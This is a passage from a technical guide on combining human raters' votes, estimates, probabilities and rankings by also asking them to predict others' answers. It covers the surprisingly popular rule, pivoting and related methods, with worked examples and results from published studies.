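The rule fails when raters' starting belief is so strong that no private clue can change anyone's vote. In an example from McCoy and Prelec, 80% of raters receive a clue pointing to answer A if A is true, and 70% do if B is true. If raters start out 70% sure of A, even those whose clue points to B still think A more likely, at 61%. Everyone votes for A and predicts that everyone will, so neither answer is more popular than predicted. The theorem still applies if the organiser moves the cutoff, for example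 by asking raters to vote for A only if they think it at least two thirds likely. If B is true, 70% then vote for A against an average prediction of 77%, so the rule selects B.

### How the rule fails

The rule overturns a wrong majority only if raters overestimate the size of that majority on average. This becomes harder as the misconception spreads. Suppose 97% of raters vote for the wrong answer and predict that 95% will. Even if the other 3% all predicted 100%, the average prediction would be only about 95%. The wrong answer would still be more popular than predicted, so the rule would choose it. An ideal rater would have predicted more than 97%, but most sensible people would leave a little room for disagreement, which brings the average below the actual vote.

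The method can also fail when informed raters don't realise how unusual their knowledge is. Suppose 40% of raters know the truth but expect only 20% of raters to get the question wrong, while the 60% who are wrong predict that 70% will share their answer. The average prediction for the wrong answer is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70%, or 50%. It gets 60%, which is more than predicted, so the method selects it. To prevent this, the informed raters would have had to predict that more than 45% would get the question wrong.

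People tend to expect others to agree with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. McCoy and Prelec cite a study that asked undergraduates whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half said they would, and they predicted that 61% of other students would too. Those who refused predicted that 30% would. Some of this difference is rational, because a rater's own opinion is evidence about other people's. The model includes this rational part, so "yes" voters on Philadelphia predict a "yes" share 14 points higher than "no" voters do. The rule fails if informed raters expect much more agreement than the evidence justifies.

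The rule can also fail because people who expect to be outvoted are not always right. Suppose 5% of raters believe a conspiracy theory and expect 4% of raters to believe it, while the other 95% expect 3%. The average prediction is about 3%, but the theory gets 5% of the vote, so the rule selects it as true. The same can happen with a sophisticated mistake, such as a false correction of something most people rightly believe. Its supporters know the ordinary answer and why people give it, so they predict the vote well, while everyone else has never heard of the correction and underestimates its support. This can't happen in the model, because people with a common prior would all know how many believers to expect if the theory were true and how many if it were false. Real raters often don't know this, and the rule can then replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

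With few raters, the rule can fail by chance. In the Philadelphia example, the rule picks "no" if fewer than five sixths of the raters vote "yes". Each rater votes "yes" with probability 2/3, so the rule is right about 90% of the time with ten raters and more than 99% of the time with 50. But this example is easy, because the vote shares in the two cases differ by 29 points. In McCoy and Prelec's example, with equal starting odds, they differ by only 10 points. If B is true, the rule is right about 78% of the time with 50 raters and needs around 500 to reach 99%.

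Prelec and colleagues also simulated ideal raters on questions with randomly chosen starting beliefs and vote shares. Single raters were right 75% of the time and the majority of a large pool was right 86% of the time, while the surprisingly popular rule was almost never wrong in large pools. But this advantage is hard to demonstrate. The difference between the rule and a majority vote was statistically significant in only 392 of 1,000 simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 raters each.

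Raters who have no idea how others will vote may guess 50%. Such guesses pull the average prediction towards 50%, and if everyone made them, the rule would pick the same answer as a majority vote. In the Philadelphia example, "no" still wins as long as fewer than 46% of raters guess 50%.

Dishonest predictions do more damage. A rater who wants "yes" to win can predict that nobody will vote for it, which makes "yes" look more popular than expected. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" wins if slightly more than a sixth of the pool does this. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, point out that the original rule does not account for raters who care about the result. Their example is a university department voting on a job candidate, where some members would accept or reject the person regardless of quality. Payment can discourage false reports from raters who care more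 about the money than about the outcome.

Finally, the evidence may mislead the whole pool. Suppose something unusual, such as an error in a standard reference book, makes people vote on Philadelphia as if it were the capital, and 95% say "yes". Their predictions are the same as before, 86% from "yes" voters and 71% from "no" voters, with an average of 85%. "Yes" is 10 points more popular than predicted, so the method wrongly chooses it. For this reason, Prelec and colleagues suggest asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence".

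### Recovering the vote shares themselves

The surprisingly popular rule uses the average prediction and ignores how predictions vary with raters' beliefs. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) introduces population-mean-based aggregation, which uses this variation to work out how people would have responded in each possible case.

A version of this method for votes works on the Philadelphia numbers. "No" voters give "yes" a probability of 1/6 and predict that 5/7 of raters will vote for it. "Yes" voters give it 2/3 and predict 6/7. The predicted share rises by 1/7 as the probability rises by 1/2. On a straight line through these two points, a rater certain of "yes" would predict 20/21, and one certain of "no" would predict 2/3. These are the vote shares the model started from, and the organiser has recovered them without knowing them beforehand.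 The actual share voting "yes" was 2/3, which matches the prediction of a rater certain of "no", so the answer is "no".

In the main version, raters give a probability for each possible answer and predict the whole pool's average probability. A linear regression of the predictions on the raters' own probabilities estimates, for each answer, what the average would be if that answer were true. The organiser then chooses the answer whose estimated average is closest to the actual average. The method works for any finite number of answers, but only if raters' beliefs differ enough to fit the regression.

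With three or more answers, the original rule can go wrong even if raters are ideal, because more than one answer can beat its prediction. Chen and colleagues construct an example in which the first of three answers is true, and compare the pool's average beliefs with what a rater holding one particular clue would expect:

| | Answer 1 (true) | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average probability | 43.1% | 27.4% | 29.5% |
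| Average this rater expects | 42.9% | 24.8% | 32.3% |

Answers 1 and 2 both do better than expected, and Answer 2 does so by more. Prelec and colleagues have their own method for several answers. It multiplies each answer's vote share by a factor based on how well its supporters predict the other answers and how well the supporters of other answers predict it. For answer k, the score is

(share voting for k) × Σᵢ (share k's voters predict for i) / (share i's voters predict for k)

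They prove that the correct answer gets the highest score if the people who vote for an answer always give it a higher probability than anyone else does. This condition can fail too. In the example from Chen and colleagues, raters who vote for Answer 1 give it a probability of 40%, while raters who vote for Answer 2 give Answer 1 a probability of 45%, and the method again picks Answer 2.

Chen and colleagues also calculate how much bias in the predictions their method can withstand once individual errors have canceled out in a large pool. The method still finds the truth if, for any two answers, the sizes of the bias when each is true add up to less than the difference between the pool's average beliefs in the two cases. If the averages differ by 20 percentage points, biases of 9 points in each case are harmless, but biases of 11 points may not be. This guarantee requires raters' errors about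 the pool to be unrelated to their own beliefs about the answer, so it does not cover informed raters who overestimate how many others know the truth, since only those raters make that mistake.

The method also still needs raters to have separate clues. Chen and colleagues assume that, given the truth, each rater's information is nearly independent of that of all but a limited number of others. They consider this natural for product reviews based on personal experience, but not for a political question on which everyone relies on the same few noisy news sources. Their guarantee for finite pools is very cautious. With average beliefs as far apart as in the Philadelphia example, their formula requires at least 9,000 raters for 95% certainty, although far fewer would normally be enough.

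Chen and colleagues prove that, in a small pool, also asking raters to predict one another's predictions, and so on to higher levels, cannot repair all the remaining failures. For any finite number of levels, there are two situations in which raters give identical reports at every level asked about, yet their combined information settles the question in one and leaves the answers equally likely in the other. Only the complete, infinite series of predictions would always distinguish such situations.

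### Models that infer expertise

McCoy and Prelec treat the same problem as statistical estimation. Their model assumes that raters make random errors in both their votes and their predictions. A computer then searches for the combinations of starting beliefs, clue frequencies and true answer that best explain the data. This gives a probability for each answer rather than just a winner, so the organiser can see which questions are close.

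When the same raters answer many questions, the model can also estimate each rater's expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. If an ordinary rater has a probability p of receiving the correct clue, a rater with expertise e has a probability of p + e(1 − p). On a question where only 40% of ordinary raters would receive the correct clue, a rater with an expertise of 0.5 would have a 70% chance of receiving it. Older models infer expertise from agreement, assuming that people who often give the same answers as others draw on a common source of truth. If most raters share a misconception, these models may rate the people who hold it as the experts.

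McCoy and Prelec's model depends on the meta-predictions to avoid this. When they removed the meta-predictions, its results became almost identical to those of a majority vote. The lower limit of 0 on expertise also matters. If the model allowed negative values, which would represent people systematically drawn to wrong clues, it could classify a minority that was always right as one that was always wrong.

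The model still assumes that raters know the starting probabilities and how common each clue is. McCoy and Prelec accept that this is unrealistic in some fields, such as medicine, where a specialist may know how rare a disease is while other raters do not. They could partly check the assumption for the state capitals. The starting probability that the model inferred for each city correlated at about 0.5 with the number of web pages mentioning the city and state together, which suggests that it reflected something most people knew.

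### Ranking answers by depth of reasoning

All these methods require the organiser to list the possible answers in advance, and the list will omit the right one if nobody has thought of it. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) extends the surprisingly popular approach to open questions by asking people to name the answers they expect to be most common. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021) also collects each rater's own answer and one or more answers that others might give, but uses them to rank answers by depth of reasoning.

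One of their questions was how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. Of 217 people, many of them students at leading Chinese universities, 134 said 3, which is the ratio of the two circumferences. Only 16 gave the correct answer, 4. The small circle turns four times because its centre travels around a path with four times its radius.

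The ranking assumes that people who reason more deeply can reproduce the thinking of those who stop earlier, but not the reverse. Someone who has worked out that the answer is 4 has probably thought of 3 on the way, while someone who stopped at 3 has no reason to think of 4. Kong and colleagues count how many people gave each combination of answer and prediction, then rank the answers so that, as far as possible, people predict answers at or below the level of their own. The best order maximises the sum of the squared counts for combinations in which the predicted answer ranks below the person's own. In the circle problem, this puts 4 at the top.

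The method can order the answers even when people don't foresee every simpler mistake. One problem asks for the probability that a taxi was blue, given that 15% of the city's taxis are blue and a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was blue. People who gave the correct answer, 41%, predicted the common mistake of 80%, which ignores how rare blue taxis are. They didn't predict the stranger answers of 12% and 20%, but people who answered 80% did, and that was enough to place all the answers in order.

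The number of people who give an answer does not directly affect its rank, but it limits the evidence for ranking it highly. At most 16 people could both answer 4 and predict 3, so if 17 of the 134 who answered 3 had mentioned 4 as a likely mistake, the comparison between those two answers would have favoured 3. Kong and colleagues also discard answers given by 3% of people or fewer, so a correct answer that rare is never ranked. The method has the same difficulty with sophisticated mistakes as the surprisingly popular rule, since people who replace the ordinary answer with a false correction can still predict that others will give the ordinary one.

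### Which failures show without an answer key

Some failures can be detected from the votes and predictions. In the two-answer model, every prediction lies between the actual vote share and the share in the case that did not occur, so all predictions should fall on the same side of the actual share. Individual raters are too erratic for this test, but the organiser can apply it to the average prediction of each group of voters. The table shows the results for several of the examples above. All figures refer to the wrong answer, and those for the misconception that nearly everyone holds are based on the assumption that the informed 3% predict that 90% of raters will choose it.

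| Case | Actual share | Predicted by its voters | Predicted by other raters | Average prediction | Does the rule give the right answer? | Both groups on the same side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 67% | 86% | 71% | 81% | Yes | Yes |
| Nearly everyone is wrong | 97% | 95% | 90% | 95% | No | Yes |
| Informed raters expect too much agreement | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50% | No | **No** |
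| A small minority believes a conspiracy theory | 5% | 4% | 3% | 3% | No | Yes |
| Evidence misleads the pool | 95% | 86% | 71% | 85% | No | Yes |

Only the failure where informed raters expect too much agreement is detectable from the data, because one group's prediction is above 60% and the other's is below it. The remaining failures produce data that would be normal if the other answer were true.

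Poor predictions and small samples are easier to notice. If many raters predict 50% on every question, the organiser can see that the predictions contain little information. A statistical test can show whether the gap between the actual and predicted shares is larger than chance would produce. When Chen and colleagues applied the surprisingly popular rule to average beliefs about the prices of 20 digital artworks, the gap was not significant at the 10% level for 16 of them. Their own regression method may be unreliable when the actual average is far from every estimated average, or when the estimates are too close together to tell apart. Manipulation may show up as a cluster of predictions near 0% or 100%.

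Kong and colleagues calculate an index of how badly the answers and predictions fit their ranking model. The fit was better on questions where the top-ranked answer was correct, so they propose the index as a measure of reliability. An organiser could use it to decide which verdicts to check first. But a good fit shows only that some raters can predict how others think, and people with a sophisticated misconception can do that too.

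## Combining probabilities, quantities and rankings with predictions about others

Besides voting, raters score AI outputs, estimate probabilities and rank several answers from best to worst. The surprisingly popular rule does not directly apply to these judgments, but related rules do. In most of them, each rater gives a judgment and predicts the other raters' average, and the rule uses the difference between the two to correct for information that everyone shares.

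### Pivoting away from shared information

Suppose ten raters estimate how many minutes a skilled programmer would need to check a long AI-written program. They all know of one earlier case, which took 100 minutes. Each has also worked on one similar program, and these private cases average 140 minutes, which is the correct answer. Each rater trusts the two cases equally.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
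|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private case | 80 | 100 | 108 | 120 | 132 | 148 | 160 | 172 | 180 | 200 | 140 |
| Estimate | 90 | 100 | 104 | 110 | 116 | 124 | 130 | 136 | 140 | 150 | 120 |
| Prediction of others' average | 95 | 100 | 102 | 105 | 108 | 112 | 115 | 118 | 120 | 125 | 110 |

Rater 10 averages 100 and 200 to get 150. This is the rater's best guess at the truth, so it is also the best guess at the average of the others' private cases. The others will mix their cases with the shared 100, so rater 10 predicts that their estimates will average 125.

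The mean estimate is 20 minutes too low because it gives half its weight to the shared case, however many raters of this kind take part. But the mean prediction of others is lower still, and the size of that gap depends on how far the mean is from the truth. If w is the weight that raters put on private information, then

mean estimate = (1 − w) × shared information + w × average private information

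mean prediction = (1 − w) × shared information + w × mean estimate

Subtracting one line from the other removes the shared information. Rearranging gives

average private information = mean estimate + (mean estimate − mean prediction)/w

With w at 0.5, this is 120 + 10/0.5, or 140.

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) calls the method pivoting. It separates the shared information from the private information and recombines them in the best proportions. For a large pool, the best estimate is almost exactly the average private information. In a small pool, the shared case still deserves some weight, but only as much as one private case. The ten raters have one shared case and ten private ones, all equally good, so the best estimate is (100 + 10 × 140)/11, or 136.4.

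An organiser rarely knows w. Palley and Soll therefore propose minimal pivoting, which moves the mean by the gap itself:

minimal pivot = mean estimate + (mean estimate − mean prediction)

This gives 130 and removes half the error. This adjustment would remove all of the error only if w were 1, so in theory it moves in the right direction but not far enough. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes moving by twice the gap, which gives 140. That is exactly right here only because w is one half.

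Rilling's model also allows for raters who have only the shared information. If a fraction p of the raters have private information, the full correction divides the gap by pw instead of w. The product pw is the overall weight of private information in the mean. The table shows how the rules' results depend on pw when the shared information is 100 and the truth is 140.

| Weight of private information (pw) | Mean estimate | Mean prediction | Gap | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Full correction |
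|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 108 | 101.6 | 6.4 | 114.4 | 120.8 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 130 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.8 | 132 | 125.6 | 6.4 | 138.4 | 144.8 | 140 |

The gap is 6.4 in both the top and bottom rows, but the mean is 32 too low in one and 8 too low in the other, so we can use the two averages to tell which way to adjust the mean but not by how much.

Rilling chose a multiple of two because, under the model, it is the largest that cannot increase the error of the mean. Moving by c times the gap multiplies that error by 1 − c × pw, which always lies between −1 and 1 if c is 2 or less. The correction may still overshoot. Rilling also calculates that the neutral pivot would be closer than the minimal one 94% of the time if p and w were each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, but this starting assumption is arbitrary. The minimal pivot is better when pw is above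 two thirds, as it may be when most raters have strong evidence of their own.

All these guarantees require the private information to be right on average, which a shared misconception can prevent. If the raters misremembered their private cases as 20 minutes longer than they were, those cases would average 160 and the mean estimate would be 130. The full correction would move the estimate to 160, doubling the error from 10 to 20 minutes. Rilling's theorem also excludes pools in which the knowledgeable raters all have the same extra information. Pivoting can still improve the estimate in such pools, but errors in that information do not average out, so they remain even after the full correction. If everyone knows exactly the same things, they all give the same estimate and predict it for everyone else, so there is no gap between estimates and predictions to use.

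Raters who expect too much agreement weaken the correction. If each of the ten raters predicted that the others' average would be halfway between the prediction in the table and their own estimate, the mean prediction would rise from 110 to 115 and the minimal pivot would fall from 130 to 125. The result is worse if raters wrongly think that other people give high estimates. If the mean prediction were 125, the minimal pivot would be 115, which is further from the truth than the mean estimate.

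Organisers can pivot probabilities and bounded scores in the same way, but the result may fall outside the possible range. For example, a mean probability of 90% and a mean prediction of 75% give a neutral pivot of 120%. Rilling replaces such results with the nearest possible value.

### Estimating the size of the correction

We can estimate the missing weight from the individual answers. In the table of ten raters, a rater whose estimate is 10 minutes higher than another's predicts an average that is 5 minutes higher. This slope of 0.5 is the weight on private information. In Rilling's model, where some raters have only the shared information, the slope equals pw.

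*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) uses this relationship in knowledge-weighted averaging. The method chooses a weight for each rater so that the weighted average of the raters' predictions comes as close as possible to the pool's actual average, then applies the same weights to their estimates. In the equations above, a rater's prediction is the shared part plus w times that rater's own estimate, and the actual average is the same shared part plus w times the average private information. If a weighted group's predictions match the actual average, its weighted estimate must therefore match the average private information.

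Palley and Satopää also allow for noise in the answers. Minimising the error expression in their published code, *R/knowledge_gap.R*, gives the estimate

x̄ + k/(k² + d) × (x̄ − ō)

Here x̄ is the mean estimate and ō is the mean of the raters' predictions for the whole pool, themselves included. The slope k measures how much these predictions rise with raters' own estimates, and d grows with the scatter around that slope. In a large pool, d is close to zero and the formula becomes a pivot with the unknown weight filled in.

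The software manual, Satopää and Palley's *Package 'metaggR'*, has an example with six raters. They estimate 50, 134, 206, 290, 326 and 374, and predict that the others will average 26, 92, 116, 218, 218 and 206. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Turn each prediction into one for the whole pool by including the rater's own estimate. For the first rater this is (50 + 5 × 26)/6, or 30.
2. Average these predictions. The result is 160, while the actual mean estimate is 230, so the gap is 70.
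3. Fit a straight line through the six pairs of estimates and predictions. Its slope is 0.688, and without noise the answer would be 230 + 70/0.688, or about 332.
4. Allow for the scatter around the line. With d at 0.012, the answer falls slightly, to 329.

For the ten raters above, whose answers contain no noise, the formula gives 136.4. This is the best possible estimate from their eleven cases.

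The method has to allow negative weights because shared information may pull every estimate to the same side of the truth, and an average with only positive weights can never leave the range of the estimates. Negative weights also make the result sensitive to extreme answers. When Satopää and Palley add a seventh rater who estimates 1,000 and predicts 400, the ordinary mean rises from 230 to 340, but the knowledge-weighted estimate jumps from 329 to 630. Their software warns the organiser if removing one rater would change the result by an unusually large amount, and it can leave that rater out. The organiser should look at the answer first, since the rater may have made a typing error or be the only one who knows the truth. The method needs at least five raters, or six for this check.

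When raters expect too much agreement, the gap shrinks and the slope steepens. If raters again put the average halfway between the model's prediction and their own estimate, the gap falls from 10 to 5 and the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In a large pool, the estimate would then be about 127 instead of 140.

The wording of the questions also matters. In one of Palley and Satopää's experiments, people saw a picture of a meal and estimated its calories. On the next screen, they saw their estimate again, read that other participants would answer the same question, and predicted the average of those people's guesses. They could then give a final estimate of their own. An organiser who copies this procedure should keep each rater's first and final estimates, because thinking about other people may pull raters towards the common view.

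### Finding the truth among the estimates

Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, avoids estimating a weight at all. The surprising overshoot rule counts how many raters' predictions of others are above the actual mean estimate, and uses that count to choose one of the estimates:

1. Calculate the mean estimate.
2. Find the share of raters who predicted a higher average than this.
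3. Choose the estimate that has the same share of estimates above it.

In the table of ten raters, the mean estimate is 120. Only rater 10 predicted more than that, so the share is 10%. The estimate with 10% of the others above it is rater 9's estimate of 140, which is correct.

The rule works because a rater's prediction and the actual mean of a large pool have a part in common. The prediction is this part plus w times the rater's own estimate, and the actual mean is this part plus w times the truth. A rater therefore predicts too high an average exactly when the rater's own estimate is above the truth. The organiser can count the predictions that are too high to find how many estimates are too high, without knowing the truth.

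The same comparison shows whether the mean needs correcting. Half of the ten estimates are above 120, but only a tenth of the predictions are. Peker calls this difference an overshoot surprise. The mean is too low when a smaller share of predictions than of estimates exceeds it, and too high when a larger share does. If the shared information were accurate, the two proportions would be equal.

Because the rule chooses from the estimates that raters gave, it cannot reach a truth that lies outside them. If rater 9 had not taken part and the remaining estimates had all been between 90 and 130, the rule could have returned at most 130. It can also go wrong when raters cluster around a few values, since a small error in the count may then move the result from one cluster to another. Peker therefore expects it to work best in larger pools whose members disagree widely. The rule is less sensitive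 than knowledge-weighted averaging to an extreme prediction, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above the mean, not on how far above.

Peker developed the rule for probabilities. The model treats each event as the flip of a biased coin and assumes that raters have seen different samples of flips. This model suits questions such as how often a program will fail. It suits factual claims less well, because a claim is either true or false and there are no repeated flips for raters to learn from.

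### Giving more weight to raters who differ from their own predictions

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, start from a model of true-or-false claims. All raters share the same starting probability, and each then receives private evidence, which is more informative for experts than for novices. Evidence that moves a rater a long way from the starting probability also opens a wide gap between the rater's own probability and the average that the rater expects from others. Meta-probability weighting uses this gap as a sign of expertise. If rater i gives probability pᵢ and predicts an average of mᵢ, the combined probability is

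Σᵢ |pᵢ − mᵢ| pᵢ / Σᵢ |pᵢ − mᵢ|

Suppose five raters judge whether a claim in an AI-written answer is true. Four give it a probability of 70% and expect others to average 65%. The fifth gives it 10% and expects others to average 60%. The gap between a rater's own probability and their prediction is 5 points for each of the first four and 50 for the fifth. Weighting the probabilities by these gaps gives a combined probability of (4 × 5 × 70% + 50 × 10%)/70, or 27%, compared with an ordinary average of 58%.

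The fifth rater would get the same weight whether they knew a fact that refutes the claim or had misread it. An informed rater who gives the claim 10% and expects everyone else to do the same would get no weight. Martinie and colleagues prove only that experts will get more weight than novices on average, and they acknowledge that the weighted average may be worse than a simple average on a particular question. Their model also assumes a common prior.

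They also push the combined probability p away from 50%, because averages of forecasts tend to be too cautious:

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

They set a to 2.5, which they took from an earlier study of forecasts about world events. This value turns the 27% in the example into 8%. It would also turn the ordinary average of 58% into 69%, so if a shared misconception has put the average on the wrong side of 50%, this step moves it further from the truth.

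Martinie and colleagues' questionnaire asked for both a true-or-false vote and a probability, which provided a useful check on careless answers. They dropped a participant's answers to a question if the two contradicted each other. The same group later adapted the surprisingly popular rule to probabilities in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, so that raters with more informative evidence should always get more weight.

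### Choosing the side that predicts others better

Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, propose a simpler rule, meant for people without statistical training to understand. Raters give a probability that a claim is true and predict the average probability all raters will give. The organiser separates raters who gave probabilities above 50% from those who gave probabilities below it, then averages each side's predictions. The combined probability is the average probability given by the side whose average prediction is closer to the actual average.

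In Zhang and colleagues' example, two people think a statement is false and four think it is true. The six people's average probability that it is true is 60%. The two who think it is false predicted, on average, that this figure would be 55%, an error of 5 points. The other four predicted 75%, an error of 15 points. The rule selects "false", the side with the smaller error, and gives the statement a probability of 25%, the average of those two people's own probabilities.

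The rule assumes that raters who are right about a question are also better at predicting the pool's answers. This always holds in the Bayesian model behind the surprisingly popular rule, because the error in a rater's prediction is proportional to the rater's doubt about the truth. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" voters overestimate the "yes" share by 19 points and "no" voters by only 5.

With real raters, the assumption can fail in the ways the previous section described. When applied to vote shares, the rule gives the same answers as the surprisingly popular rule on all five cases in that section's last table, so it is right about Philadelphia and wrong about the other four. Another weakness is that the rule compares group averages, in which individual errors may cancel out. If half of one side predicts 30 points too high and the other half 30 points too low, that side's average is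 perfect, and it beats opponents who were each only 10 points off.

### Rankings

If raters rank several answers, an organiser could in principle treat every ranking as a separate option and apply the surprisingly popular method for several answers. But four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, five in 120 and ten in more than 3.6 million. Each rater would have to predict what percentage of people will choose each ranking, and the pool of raters would have to be much larger than the number of rankings for the vote shares to be informative.

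Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, therefore collect only partial information. Raters never give percentages, which people find difficult. They name a top choice or put the options in order, and answer a similar question about other people. The study compared six formats:

| Format | Rater's own answer | Prediction about others |
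|---|---|---|
| Top-None | The best option | None |
| Top-Top | The best option | The option most people will choose as best |
| Top-Rank | The best option | All options in order of how many people will choose each as best |
| Rank-None | A full ranking | None |
| Rank-Top | A full ranking | The option most people will rank first |
| Rank-Rank | A full ranking | The most common full ranking |

The 720 participants took longer on questions with more complex predictions and on the tutorials that explained them, but they rated all six formats as about equally difficult. Each tutorial gave participants a set of beliefs and had them express those beliefs in the right format before they could continue. An organiser should copy this step, because raters can easily confuse what they think with what they expect others to say.

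To combine the answers, Hosseini and colleagues break the ranking into pairs. Four answers make only six pairs and ten make 45. For each pair, A and B, the organiser works out which one each rater placed higher and which one the rater expects others to place higher. If a rater named only a top choice and it was neither A nor B, the organiser leaves that rater out of the comparison. The organiser then applies the method that Prelec and colleagues designed for several answers. With two options, it simplifies to a comparison of two products, and A wins if

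(share who put A above B) × (share that A's supporters expect to put B above A)

is greater than the same product with A and B exchanged. Suppose 70% of raters put A above B and expect only 15% to disagree, while the other 30% expect 80% to disagree with them. A scores 0.70 × 0.15, or 0.105, and B scores 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.24. B wins because its supporters knew they would be outvoted.

This calculation needs percentages, which the raters did not give. Hosseini and colleagues replace each prediction with a number that depends on the rater's vote and on two settings, one above 50% and one below. They chose the settings separately for each format by trying many values on 15 questions with known answers. Unlike the other rules in this section, this one therefore needs such questions before it can be used. Settings that suit questions about film earnings may not suit medical answers.

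The winners of the separate pairs may not form a consistent ranking, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. To find the best answer, Hosseini and colleagues choose the one that wins the most pairs and break ties at random. Top-choice formats order the weaker answers poorly, since few raters will have named any of them. In their study, a more detailed prediction improved accuracy more than a more detailed vote did, so an organiser who can make only one of the two questions more detailed should choose the prediction.

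### Matching the rule to the judgment

| Judgment format | What to ask | Rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which is right, and what share of raters will choose each? | Surprisingly popular rule | Informed raters do not expect to be outvoted |
| Quantity or score, with little known about the raters | What is your estimate, and what will the others average? | Minimal or neutral pivot | The private information shares a bias, or raters misjudge the others |
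| Quantity or score, with at least five careful raters | The same | Knowledge-weighted averaging | One extreme answer changes the result |
| Quantity or probability, with a large pool that disagrees widely | The same | Surprising overshoot | No rater's estimate is close to the truth |
| Probability that a claim is true, with a few suspected experts | How likely is it, and what average probability will others give? | Meta-probability weighting | A confident, mistaken outsider gets the most weight |
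| Probability that a claim is true, where the organiser must explain the verdict simply | The same | The side that predicts others better | People with a sophisticated misconception predict others well |
| Ranking of several answers | Which is best, and in what order of popularity will others place them? | Surprisingly popular rule applied to pairs | Settings fitted to other questions do not transfer |

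## How the prediction-based rules have performed with people

Most tests of these rules use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often each rule is right. On factual questions with a tempting wrong answer, the rules make far fewer errors than a majority vote. On questions about sport and elections, they do about as well as a majority vote, or slightly better when the raters know the subject.

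### The first 490 items

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule in seven studies:

| Question | Raters | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city, the largest in its state, the state capital? | 51 MIT business students | 50 |
| The same | 32 Princeton students | 50 |
| The same | 33 members of MIT | 50 |
| Is this trivia statement true? | 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks | 80 |
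| Is this skin lesion benign or malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 20 MIT graduate students | 90 |
| The same | 20 art professionals | 90 |

Over all 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote (P < 0.0005). It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals and 14% fewer on trivia.

In the three studies where raters also stated their confidence, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer than a method that picks the answer whose supporters are most confident, but that difference could be due to chance. The paper bases these figures on 290 items, although the three studies it names contain only 210.

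The state capitals suit the rule unusually well. The largest city is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states, so most of the statements are false, and many people believe the false ones. Someone who knew nothing could answer "no" every time and make only 17 errors. Prelec and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the accuracy a method would reach by chance given how often it answers "yes" and "no". The surprisingly popular rule had the highest kappa in all seven studies.

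### Why trivia gained less

The majority was wrong on many of the trivia questions, so there were plenty of errors to correct. Prelec and colleagues had tested 150 statements on other people and selected 80. In that test, the majority answer was wrong on 39 of the 80, and the vote was tied on two. But the raters' predictions contained little information. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies.

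The predictions were so close to 50% that the rule behaved like a majority vote and changed very few verdicts. The trivia result's P-value of 0.031 is what an exact sign test gives when two methods disagree on six items and one is right on all six. Six errors are 14% of about 43, so the rule apparently corrected six of about 43 wrong majorities and overturned no correct ones.

The predictions may have been so close to even because the statements made other people's answers hard to guess. It is easy to see why people would take Chicago for the capital of Illinois, but hard to guess how many people think Avogadro's constant is greater than Planck's. The raters may also have made less effort. They earned a flat $5 and spent an average of 17 seconds on all three parts of a question, while two of the three groups who answered the capitals questions could earn bonuses for accurate predictions.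 The studies differ in subject, raters and pay, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

Prelec and colleagues suggest paying raters for accurate predictions, telling them who else is in the pool, and prompting them to consider whether they are in a minority. They also suspect that raters who are asked for their confidence first confuse it with expected agreement. They had not tested any of these ideas.

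### Art prices and shared knowledge

The art studies show that the surprisingly popular rule can help even when the majority has no false belief. The problem in those studies was that a vote counts people's shared knowledge of typical prices too many times. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

That figure follows from the raters' average predictions. Professionals who voted "expensive" expected 53% of their colleagues to do the same, while those who voted "cheap" expected 14% to vote "expensive". If a share y of the panel votes "expensive", the average prediction is 0.53y + 0.14(1 − y), which is less than y when y is above 23%. The students' corresponding predictions were 46% and 22%, so their threshold is 29%.

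Professionals who voted "expensive" expected a slight majority to agree with them. The rule still worked because the others so clearly expected "cheap" to win.

Only five of the 20 students could tell expensive works from cheap ones significantly better than chance, compared with 14 of the 20 professionals. The rule removed the bias towards low prices and separated expensive from cheap works about as well as the best individuals in each group, but it did not give the panel any new knowledge of art.

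### Football, elections and basketball

The rule has also been tested on future events, unlike the earlier questions, whose answers somebody could already have known. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*, by Lee, Danileiko and Vi, gives corrected results for all 256 regular-season games of the 2017 season of the National Football League (NFL), the top American football league. Each week they recruited raters on Mechanical Turk and used the answers of the 12 to 33 people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable". The original article reported 174 correct predictions for the rule, slightly more than for a majority vote of the same people, but a coding error had attached the wrong predictions and confidence ratings to some answers. The corrected figure is 170, slightly fewer than the majority's 172.5 (a tied vote counts as half).

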